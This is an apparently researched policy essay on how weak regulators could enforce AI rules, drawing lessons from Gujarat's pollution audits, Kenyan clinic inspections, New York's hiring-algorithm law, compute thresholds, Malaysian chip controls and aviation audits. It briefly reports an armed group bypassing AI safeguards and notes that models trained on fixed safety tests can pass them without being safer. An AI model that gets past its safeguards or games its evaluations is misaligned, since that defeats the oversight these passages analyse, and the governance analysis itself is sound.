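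Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found no body responsible for combining AI incident reports across developers and countries. Even in the EU, each provider reports on its own models. Regulators in Brussels, like those in Nairobi, could therefore miss a fault that several companies' models share.

The developer is the most likely to see the pattern, because complaints about its model reach it from everywhere. It also knows how often people use a model that runs on its servers, so it could calculate a true failure rate, which drug regulators can seldom do. But it has a reason not to disclose a bad result. If the model is open-weight, even the developer may not know who is using it or what has gone wrong.

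Iradukunda proposes sharing reports through the international network of AI evaluation bodies and through agreements with individual safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. Orembo prefers a regional institute under the African Union, because most of the continent's 54 countries could not support their own. Either approach would need common terms for products and failures, and staff to analyse the reports, as VigiBase has. The authorities would also have to agree on who may see confidential reports.

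Rich countries have a selfish reason to help pay for this. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report that the armed group Boko Haram had used six widely available AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, to plan attacks and design weapons, and had bypassed their safeguards. A method that defeats a safeguard near Lake Chad will probably also work in Europe and the United States, where the same models are on sale.

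## Audit mandates: the Gujarat pollution experiment and AI audits

Audits, unlike most incident reports, can happen before any harm occurs. Illinois will let frontier developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the Indian state of Gujarat introduced the same arrangement for polluting factories in 1996. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happened when the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

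### How plants bought clean reports

Gujarat's pollution control board monitors about 20,000 plants. The state's High Court introduced audits for heavy polluters because inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visits each heavy polluter three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the board.

The formal safeguards looked strict. The board certified each four-person audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row. The board could disqualify an auditor who filed a false report.

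Plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees ($200), while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. An auditor paid only 10,000 rupees could not have taken all the samples. The board believed the reports were inaccurate, so it gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board did not follow them up.

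Duflo and colleagues checked the audits by sending engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the ordinary rules reported that 93 percent of plants met it, with 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

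### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover real measurements.
- Engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
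- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Some false reporting continued, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings.

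Checking a fifth of the readings is a strong threat to an auditor who invents many of them. If an auditor invents the results for ten plants and each has a 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, the chance that engineers visit at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group raise the estimate, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

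The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the board rarely threatened closure or cut off utilities over small violations. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, compared with over 70 percent when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Accurate reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on them.

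Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. The new rules also did nothing about plants that avoided audits. In the first year, 30 percent of plants under the new rules and 26 percent of the others filed no report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the total cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

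### Why extra inspections did little

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested whether a government could improve compliance with pollution rules by hiring more inspectors of its own. They doubled an Indian environmental regulator's inspection rate and sent the extra inspectors to plants at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

In a 2014 working paper on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited. But the extra visits did not lead the regulator to find more of the extreme polluters, those emitting over five times the limit, for which it reserved most of its costly penalties.

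The regulator's own inspectors had some idea which plants to inspect. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. But the regulator's information was still poor, and better monitoring would have cut emissions further.

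Random checks make sense for auditors, who are more careful when engineers might repeat any of their readings. But random inspections of plants waste a small staff's time on minor offenders. An agency with few inspectors could therefore check auditors at random and use their more honest reports to decide which plants to visit.

### Health inspections in Kenya

Inspections can achieve more where companies have rarely been inspected. In Kenya, inspectors used to visit only 4 percent of health facilities each year. For *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2023) worked with the government on a new inspection system and tested it in three counties. They grouped 1,348 hospitals and clinics into 273 local markets and randomly chose 186 of them for regular inspections over 13 months.

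Inspectors scored each facility on a published checklist of 471 items. Facilities with no valid licence or a score below 10 percent faced immediate closure. Those that scored between 11 and 40 percent had three months to improve before the next visit, and those above 60 percent faced no risk of closure.

The government trained 12 inspectors, but absences left an average of six at work, or one for about 150 facilities. When the researchers' own staff scored the facilities several months later, those in the inspected markets scored 5.2 percentage points higher on average than the others, which averaged 35.5 percent. The gain was 0.49 standard deviations and was larger in private facilities than in public ones. The facilities received no money, yet they improved more on buildings, equipment and costlier supplies than on written procedures, a requirement they could have met by printing a page.

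The Kenyan system was also cheap. A mentoring programme for private clinics in Tanzania cost more than $8,000 per facility, 26 to 28 times as much as the Kenyan system, which implies a Kenyan cost of roughly $300. Comparable Kenyan facilities improved by twice as many percentage points as the Tanzanian clinics.

Enforcement was slow and incomplete. Closing a facility took an average of 70 days instead of the planned one day, and only 6 percent of facilities went through the full cycle of three inspections. Some closed clinics reopened without a licence, and new clinics replaced others. Owners may have invested because they overestimated the risk of closure, in which case the effect could fade as they learn how slowly the government acts. Bedoya and colleagues also had no data on infections or deaths, so they can't show that patients became healthier.

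The Kenyan inspectors had passed a demanding selection and training course, which a ministry might not repeat across a whole country. In Exemplars in Global Health's *Kenya shows how clear regulations and regular inspections improve quality*, Dolinger says that only one in five African countries regularly inspects health facilities in practice. Still, six inspectors with a clear checklist and a credible threat changed how hundreds of facilities operated.

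### Who checks AI systems

Most AI rules leave the checking to the company. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Ninety allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Only six are in binding law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but it does not require outside testers. One of the few binding audit rules, in Brazil, covers impact assessments of AI used by the courts.

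Kenya's stalled AI bill and a Nigerian draft law on the digital economy would each have a regulator accredit AI auditors, as financial and standards regulators accredit auditors in their own fields. The data protection commissioner of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone, can already accredit bodies that certify AI systems.

Accreditation keeps out unqualified auditors, but it does not stop a company from choosing the most lenient accredited firm, and Gujarat's auditors all had certificates. Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, so a company cannot agree to pay more for a favorable report, but an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Accreditation becomes much more useful once the regulator repeats some of the auditors' work, because the regulator then has grounds to withdraw a certificate.

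### Few audits in the Global South

A regulator that wanted to accredit auditors in Africa, Latin America or much of Asia would have little past work to judge them by. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in these regions over ten years. Governments in Latin America alone use or have planned at least 234 algorithms. The researchers found no fully published independent audit for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

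They blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, and argue that auditors will appear once somebody pays for audits. As evidence they cite their own work for the Eticas Foundation, including thirteen light assessments of systems such as a landslide warning model in Rwanda and a farming chatbot in Kenya and India. Each assessment found problems the developers could fix, at modest cost. But Eticas has a decade of experience, so a new local auditor would probably take longer and miss more. Eticas would also benefit if funders paid for more audits.

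Under that advice, development banks and foundations would make independent evaluation a condition of the AI projects they finance. Someone other than the developer would then control the auditor's fee, as in Gujarat, even in a country with no AI regulator. But funders also want their projects to look successful. In March 2020 Eticas delivered an audit of a Latin American government's model for predicting which children were at risk. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it, even though the model scored 3.9 million children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want contracts, signed before anyone knows the findings, to require publication.

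An auditor also needs access to the system being audited. When Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare algorithm in the Indian state of Telangana, the authorities refused access. A weak regulator could help at little expense by making auditor access a condition of every government contract for AI.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's audit mandate has also gone largely unenforced, even though the city has far more money than any agency in Gujarat or Kenya. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring and promotion tools to publish a yearly bias audit of the tools and to notify candidates of their use. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits measure only whether a tool's results differ by race and gender.

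Fewer than 5 percent of covered employers published an audit, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. That figure is hard to interpret because outsiders can't easily tell which employers are covered. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in the decision. An employer that has published nothing may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may say that its managers make the decisions. Some employers stopped using the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

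In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

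The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). An employer that published a flawed audit therefore ran a greater risk than one that published nothing. Complaints could not make up for this, because applicants often did not know that an algorithm had screened them. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

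Gujarat's board similarly had no definitive list of the plants that were required to have an audit. A country planning an AI audit mandate should start with such a list. It could require every large employer, bank and hospital to declare each year whether it uses AI for certain decisions. A false declaration would be much easier to prove than bias in a model, because the software's seller would have an invoice.

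### A Gujarat-style audit for AI

Each of Gujarat's four changes has a possible counterpart in AI auditing:

| Change in Gujarat | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | The regulator assigns a firm from an accredited list | There are few qualified firms, and some may already work for the company |
| Pay from a central pool | A levy on all companies that owe an audit | A foreign developer may refuse to pay |
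| Repeat measurements | A second team reruns a random fifth of the tests | The team needs the same version of the system and the same data |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Higher pay for results that the second team can reproduce | Auditors may choose tests that are easy to reproduce |

The reform would work best for local firms that use AI, because the regulator can collect a levy from them and order them to admit an auditor. A levy based on turnover would also help small firms, some of which could not afford accredited auditors under Kenya's data protection law. For frontier developers, there may be too few auditors for random assignment to make much difference. Even for New York's simpler audits, three firms produced more than half of the published reports, according to AI Audits USA.

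Auditors of complex systems also need time to learn how a client works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. The auditor might grow closer to the client in that time, which makes the repeat tests more important.

Repeating a test can be easier with software than with a chimney. Suppose an auditor reports that a bank's lending model makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases, judged against written criteria. The regulator's team draws 100 cases at random and finds ten mistakes. If the true rate were 2 percent, the chance of finding ten or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. The team can conclude that the report is wrong without knowing how the model works, provided the bank has not changed the model since the audit.

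### Tests without a pass mark

In Gujarat, the law limited particles to 150 milligrams, and two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. AI audits often have no such limit. Schwab and colleagues found sixteen kinds of check in the rules they studied, from safety testing to certification. Safety testing was the most common, with 21 provisions, but most rules that require a test don't define failure. Only two provisions cover testing how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which matters for weapons.

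Without an agreed measure, an auditor can mislead people with accurate numbers. The Latin American child-welfare model scored 0.94 for ranking children by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But at the threshold officials used, which flagged the 5 percent of children with the highest risk scores, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The authorities separated about 3 in every 1,000 children, so among 100,000 children the model would flag 5,000 and be right about roughly 220 of them, or 4 percent.

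An auditor could report the 94, the 73 or the 4, and a second team would confirm any of them. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would reward all three answers equally. The regulator therefore has to decide beforehand which number matters, how good it must be, and which groups' results to examine separately. An average over all patients would have hidden the gap Eticas found when it audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospitals when patients are getting worse. Its alerts were correct 68 percent of the time for men aged 18 to 39, but only 39 percent of the time for women of the same age.

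A developer can also train its model on the questions in a fixed test. Kenyan clinics knew their whole checklist in advance too, but a clinic that buys a steriliser to raise its score can then sterilise its instruments, while a model that has memorised the answers to a safety test may be no safer. Some of the questions therefore need to stay secret and change from year to year, which requires a body with the skill to keep writing new ones.

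A regulator with few specialists can still set pass marks for narrow uses where the right answer eventually becomes known. For example, it could require a tool that reads chest X-rays to find at least 90 percent of the tuberculosis cases that a laboratory later confirms, with separate results for men, women and each type of clinic. Doctors can help choose the pass mark, and a second team can check the tool's results against patient records. The regulator can also audit simple facts, such as whether a bank lets rejected applicants appeal to a person. For dangerous capabilities in frontier models, where specialists still disagree about what a pass would mean, the regulator would do better to rely on foreign evaluators than to accredit local auditors.

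## Compute thresholds: who can count the training runs

A regulator that can't judge whether a frontier model is dangerous can still ask how much compute was used to train it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold burdens few companies, because only a few can train frontier models and each does so once or twice a year. The paper also suggests supplying the latest AI chips only to participants in a regulatory scheme. If that worked, the few states that control the chip supply could enforce thresholds for everyone, and countries with weak regulators would have little to do.

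### The thresholds in law

| Jurisdiction | Training compute | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | The developer can argue for an exception, and the Commission can designate other models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model, report serious incidents |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology and a risk of broad, significant harm | Manage risks throughout the system's life, monitor accidents, submit the results to the minister |
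| California | 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents |

The duties look similar but differ in detail. California's depend on two terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, who found that neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU's AI Act. A developer might therefore have to report a failure to the EU but not to California, or the reverse.

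The US federal government also once required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order also covered companies that host very large computing clusters. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that it is no longer in force, so the United States, home to most frontier developers, now relies on state laws for any mandatory count of training runs.

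The AI Act lets the EU update its compute threshold but has no formula for doing so automatically, so each change needs a new decision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

### From operations to chips and megawatts

Training compute is the number of chips, multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so a developer that wants to reach 10^26 FLOP needs

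10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

Each chip also needs a share of a server, a network and a cooling system. If all of this draws 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run needs about 40 megawatts, day and night. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips manage roughly 10^15 useful operations per second and draw perhaps 2 kilowatts on the same basis, which cuts the number of chips by 60 percent and the power by more than 40 percent:

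| Training compute | H100 chips for 100 days | Power | Blackwell chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 11,600 | 23 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1,160 | 2.3 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 116 | 0.2 MW |

A patient developer could halve any of these numbers by training for 200 days.

Lower thresholds therefore require more local capacity to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce an international AI agreement, compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. Two would prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would prohibit it above 10^24 FLOP and would license or monitor it from 10^22 FLOP, or wherever someone operates the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Sixteen chips fit in two ordinary AI servers and could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. A supplier state might keep track of buildings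 with 29,000 chips, but almost every country would need its own inspectors to find every pair of servers.

### Who can see a training run

Only the developer is sure to know how much compute it used in training, and every law with a compute threshold starts from the developer's count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that the count is accurate or that the developer has disclosed every run. Outsiders have to rely on estimates. Schwab and colleagues used published third-party estimates to confirm that no country in their sample had a developer above 10^26. They treated Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada as boundary cases but placed both below the threshold.

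A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Renting 29,000 chips for 100 days suggests AI work, but the customer might be running a finished model for its users instead of training a new one. A developer can also divide a training run among providers. If it performs 4 × 10^25 operations with each of three providers, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no provider sees a run above 10^26.

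Chip sellers know who buys their chips, but not always who rents them from the buyers. A grid operator would notice a new 40-megawatt connection and know who pays for it, but can't tell from the meter whether the power is used for training or other heavy computing. Customs officers may see the chips once, inside a server, if the importer declares them properly. After that, a customer on another continent can use the chips, and only data crosses the border.

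A regulator with no AI specialists could still combine these partial views. It could use electricity connections to list large sites, ask the operators of those sites to name their biggest customers, and then ask each customer what it was training. Each step needs a legal duty to answer. Malaysia, one of the largest data centre hubs outside the countries where frontier developers are based, is an example of a country without one.

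### Malaysia's missing customer list

Malaysia approved data centre investments worth RM1.25 billion in 2021 and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, when they made up 43.9 percent of all approved investment, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The country has about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and people in the industry estimate that half of it serves the Chinese market. If H100 chips filled all 1.4 gigawatts, they could carry out about 35 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. The real number must be much lower, since many data centres do ordinary computing, but even 3 percent of the capacity would be enough for one run.

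The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and American officials suspect that some have reached China through third countries. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, responded on 14 July 2025 by announcing that a permit was now required for all exports of these chips and for shipments of them through Malaysia (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025).

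The legal duty applies only when exporters know or have reason to suspect that an unlisted item will be misused. They must then give 30 days' notice before exporting it, under the catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that the ministry relied on. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the clause is aimed at the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* likewise says notice is due when the exporter knows or believes that a restricted use is possible. If an exporter claims it suspected nothing, a prosecutor would have to prove what it knew. Nigeria's telecoms regulator had an easier task with MTN because it could check whether SIM cards were registered.

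The permit rule also covers only chips that leave. Malaysia requires no licence to import them, Teoh reports, and data centres have no duty to tell the government who their end users are. When the US authorities began to press harder in November 2026, Malaysian officials had little information of their own to offer:

- On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the local arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation, was not under investigation in Malaysia, because there was no credible evidence or formal request from abroad.
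- On 13 November his ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips, and denied having cleared any company.
- By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Megaspeed denies the allegations. Johari said he needed shipping manifests before he could act: "We cannot simply accuse."
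- On 19 November the deputy minister told Parliament that customs and other enforcement agencies would help to review chip shipments, according to Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.
- On 1 December Johari told Parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips.

The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports the objection that Malaysia couldn't be expected to enforce the American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". Gujarat's pollution board similarly didn't know which plants owed it an audit.

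Malaysia has the money and staff to regulate. It has a strategic trade law, a customs service and a communications regulator that managed to cut off Grok within days. But it did not require importers and data centres to report, having left out that duty while it was competing for investment. It could fix this fairly easily. The government knows of all 117 approved data centre projects, so officials could ask each operator for an inventory of its chips and a list of its largest customers. The government was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

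The list Johari wants would also be incomplete. It would show who bought chips from Nvidia or its distributors, but not who rents time on them or where the chips are now, so officials would still have to visit the buildings and count the chips.

### American rules for chips in other countries

Without waiting for Malaysia's records, the US government issued an export rule on 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a US licence, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, in which case a report is enough. The US commerce secretary can add countries to the list.

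A second part of the rule applies worldwide and covers customers who use the chips remotely. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

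That is a low limit by the standards of the threshold laws. At the rate assumed above, 760 chips would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its chips over several linked buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence before it switches them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm says the rule's assertions about the legal status of older arrangements of this kind are contestable.

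The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the US export control system. The United States also put Megaspeed and six affiliated companies in the region on its trade blacklist.

Malaysia complied quickly with most of this. Within two days of the US rules' publication, Johari told data centres to follow them, and by 1 December the government had ordered all 117 projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven blacklisted companies. Private lenders reacted even sooner. Before the rule came out, bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. One said that "no lender will touch you" once the US opens a probe into a company.

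This is strong evidence that a supplier state can enforce a rule on chips in a country whose own officials lack the data. The US authorities could threaten to withhold a product that data centres can't easily buy elsewhere, as Nigeria's telecoms regulator withheld services from MTN, so they did not need a Malaysian court or fine. But the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, refused to accept conditions that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia or making chips there. If those companies build an alternative supply, the threat will weaken somewhat.

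The case also shows that enforcement by a supplier state depends on information flowing in both directions, which often did not happen. Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. American exporters and the US licensing office will soon hold better records of who receives chips in Malaysia than Malaysian customs does. Unless they share those records, local inspectors won't know which buildings to visit. American officials can't enter a Malaysian data centre without permission.

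### Customer checks and location checks

Governments have gone further with customer checks than with checks on the chips themselves. The November rule requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership by companies in the restricted countries. An earlier US rule, from January 2026, set conditions on certain chip sales to China. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give the US government lists of intended cloud users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Teoh reports that Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

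These checks are for identifying a customer's nationality. They would reveal a large training run only by accident, because they don't require a data centre to report an American, French or Malaysian customer who rents 29,000 chips. Adding that duty would greatly change the rule's purpose, though it would mean little extra work for the data centre, which already has the contract and the invoices.

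A location check would show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delays. The method could spare customs officers many visits, but only if the chips have the necessary software and their owners keep it running.

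Location checks are still a proposal in threshold and export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not list them among the measures in its summary of the November rule, and Malaysia's directive relies on notices from exporters. A location check would also miss the problem the November rule targets, because a chip in Johor can train a model for a company in Shanghai without leaving its declared location.

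### Whose rules the supplier enforces

A supplier state enforces the rules it cares about. The US licensing rule applies according to where a company is headquartered, regardless of how dangerous its model is. An American developer could train a 10^27 FLOP model in Malaysia without one of the new licences, while a Chinese company would need one to train a harmless translation system on 1,000 chips. Malaysia might worry about either model, or neither. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes adding safety conditions to the export rules, but the United States has so far used the rules to keep computing power from its rivals.

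Policy in a supplier state can also change faster than a safety regime could adapt. A country that had left its enforcement to the United States would have seen its regime change repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The previous US administration published a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The next administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the Bureau of Industry and Security's policy on certain chip exports to China and Macau in January 2026, from a presumption of refusal to a case-by-case review. In November the bureau tightened the rules on Chinese customers of foreign data centres. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, attributed the tightening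 partly to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

New training sites add to the difficulty. The United States put the five countries on its licensing list because it thinks chips are likely to be diverted from them. If developers and their landlords respond by building elsewhere, the US government can extend the list, but only after it notices the new sites. Some governments may welcome the business and the lighter rules that go with it. A run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs 2.3 megawatts of newer chips, would fit in many more places than a run of 10^26 FLOP.

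### Capability below the threshold

The thresholds are based only on training compute, and developers are learning to need less of it. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. The Korean, Californian and New York rules would then no longer cover its developer, even though the model would be no safer. Better chips also reduce the hardware needed for the same run, which makes it harder to spot. Governments could lower the thresholds to keep up, but they would then cover more companies and need more inspectors, and the thresholds would lose their original advantage of leaving few companies to inspect.

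Developers can also add capability after training by letting a model reason for longer, sampling many answers and picking the best, or running several copies together. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 with these methods. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement. If it is even roughly right, a developer could do the training on 290 H100 chips, well below the limit in the US rule on remote access.

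Saving computing in training this way means the developer or its customers need more of it each time they use the model. Running such a system at scale would still require a large data centre, and a cloud provider could notice. But neither the EU's threshold nor the old American one counted computing at the time of use, so lawmakers would have to add it. They would also have to decide whose use counts, since thousands of customers may share one model.

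*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists other ways a company can avoid a threshold: distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one; retraining an existing model; and splitting a run between places with different reporting rules. In each case, the regulator has to decide which computation to add together. If the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the distilled one 10^24, a regulator that counts only the second run will treat the model as small, even though much of its ability came from the first.

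A compute threshold can oblige the developer of an open-weight model to assess and reduce risks before publishing it. Once the model is public, people in any country can run it or retrain it with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and no threshold applies to them. The importing country's chip records, electricity data and customs checks don't help detect this, because a few servers are enough.

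### Do other countries benefit from the EU's threshold?

A government that can't count training runs may still benefit if developers make their models safer for everyone to comply with EU rules. Schwab and colleagues set out two views on whether other countries benefit. Christoph argues that developers can easily vary compliance by market, selling the same model everywhere but giving European customers the full risk documents and others the legal minimum. On this view, people in Kenya or Malaysia gain little from the EU's threshold unless its requirements change the model itself. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that other countries do benefit, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and building a second version for other markets would be expensive.

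Both can be right about different duties. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons affects its behavior in every country, but a risk report helps only the regulators who receive it. Filters added around the model fall in between, because the developer could switch them off country by country, much as X limited some of its restrictions on Grok to places where the images were illegal.

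A small regulator could therefore leave the counting to others. Reliance requires a law that makes developers hand over their foreign assessments, and that law could cover any model that the EU has classified as posing systemic risk or that its developer has declared under California's law. The regulator would only need to compare two lists. It would repeat the EU's mistakes, such as missing a model that a developer had failed to declare, and it would still need leverage over a developer that refused to send the reports.

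## Global regimes with weak members: aviation, money laundering and AI

A small country can use the EU's list of risky models without promising anything in return. Under an international AI agreement, it would have to promise other members that it would enforce rules at home, and many members could not keep that promise. Two older regimes, for aviation safety and money laundering, have dealt with such members for decades. In both, outsiders check each country's enforcement, and countries that fail can lose business.

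### Aviation audits

Each country licenses and inspects its own airlines, pilots and aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how well countries do this since 1999. From 2022 to 2024 its auditors used a set of 790 questions about laws, staff, inspections, accident investigation and similar matters. Every answer is either satisfactory or not, and the score is simple:

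score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Each failure becomes a "finding", which ICAO closes only after it has checked evidence that the country has fixed the problem.

The average score of 159 countries rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Countries do best on having laws and worst on resolving the safety problems they find, which includes imposing penalties:

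| Average score | Aviation laws | Surveillance of licence holders | Resolving safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 78% | 63% | 57% |
| Western and Central Africa, 2014 | 68% | 35% | 29% |
| Western and Central Africa, 2024 | 83% | 48% | 36% |

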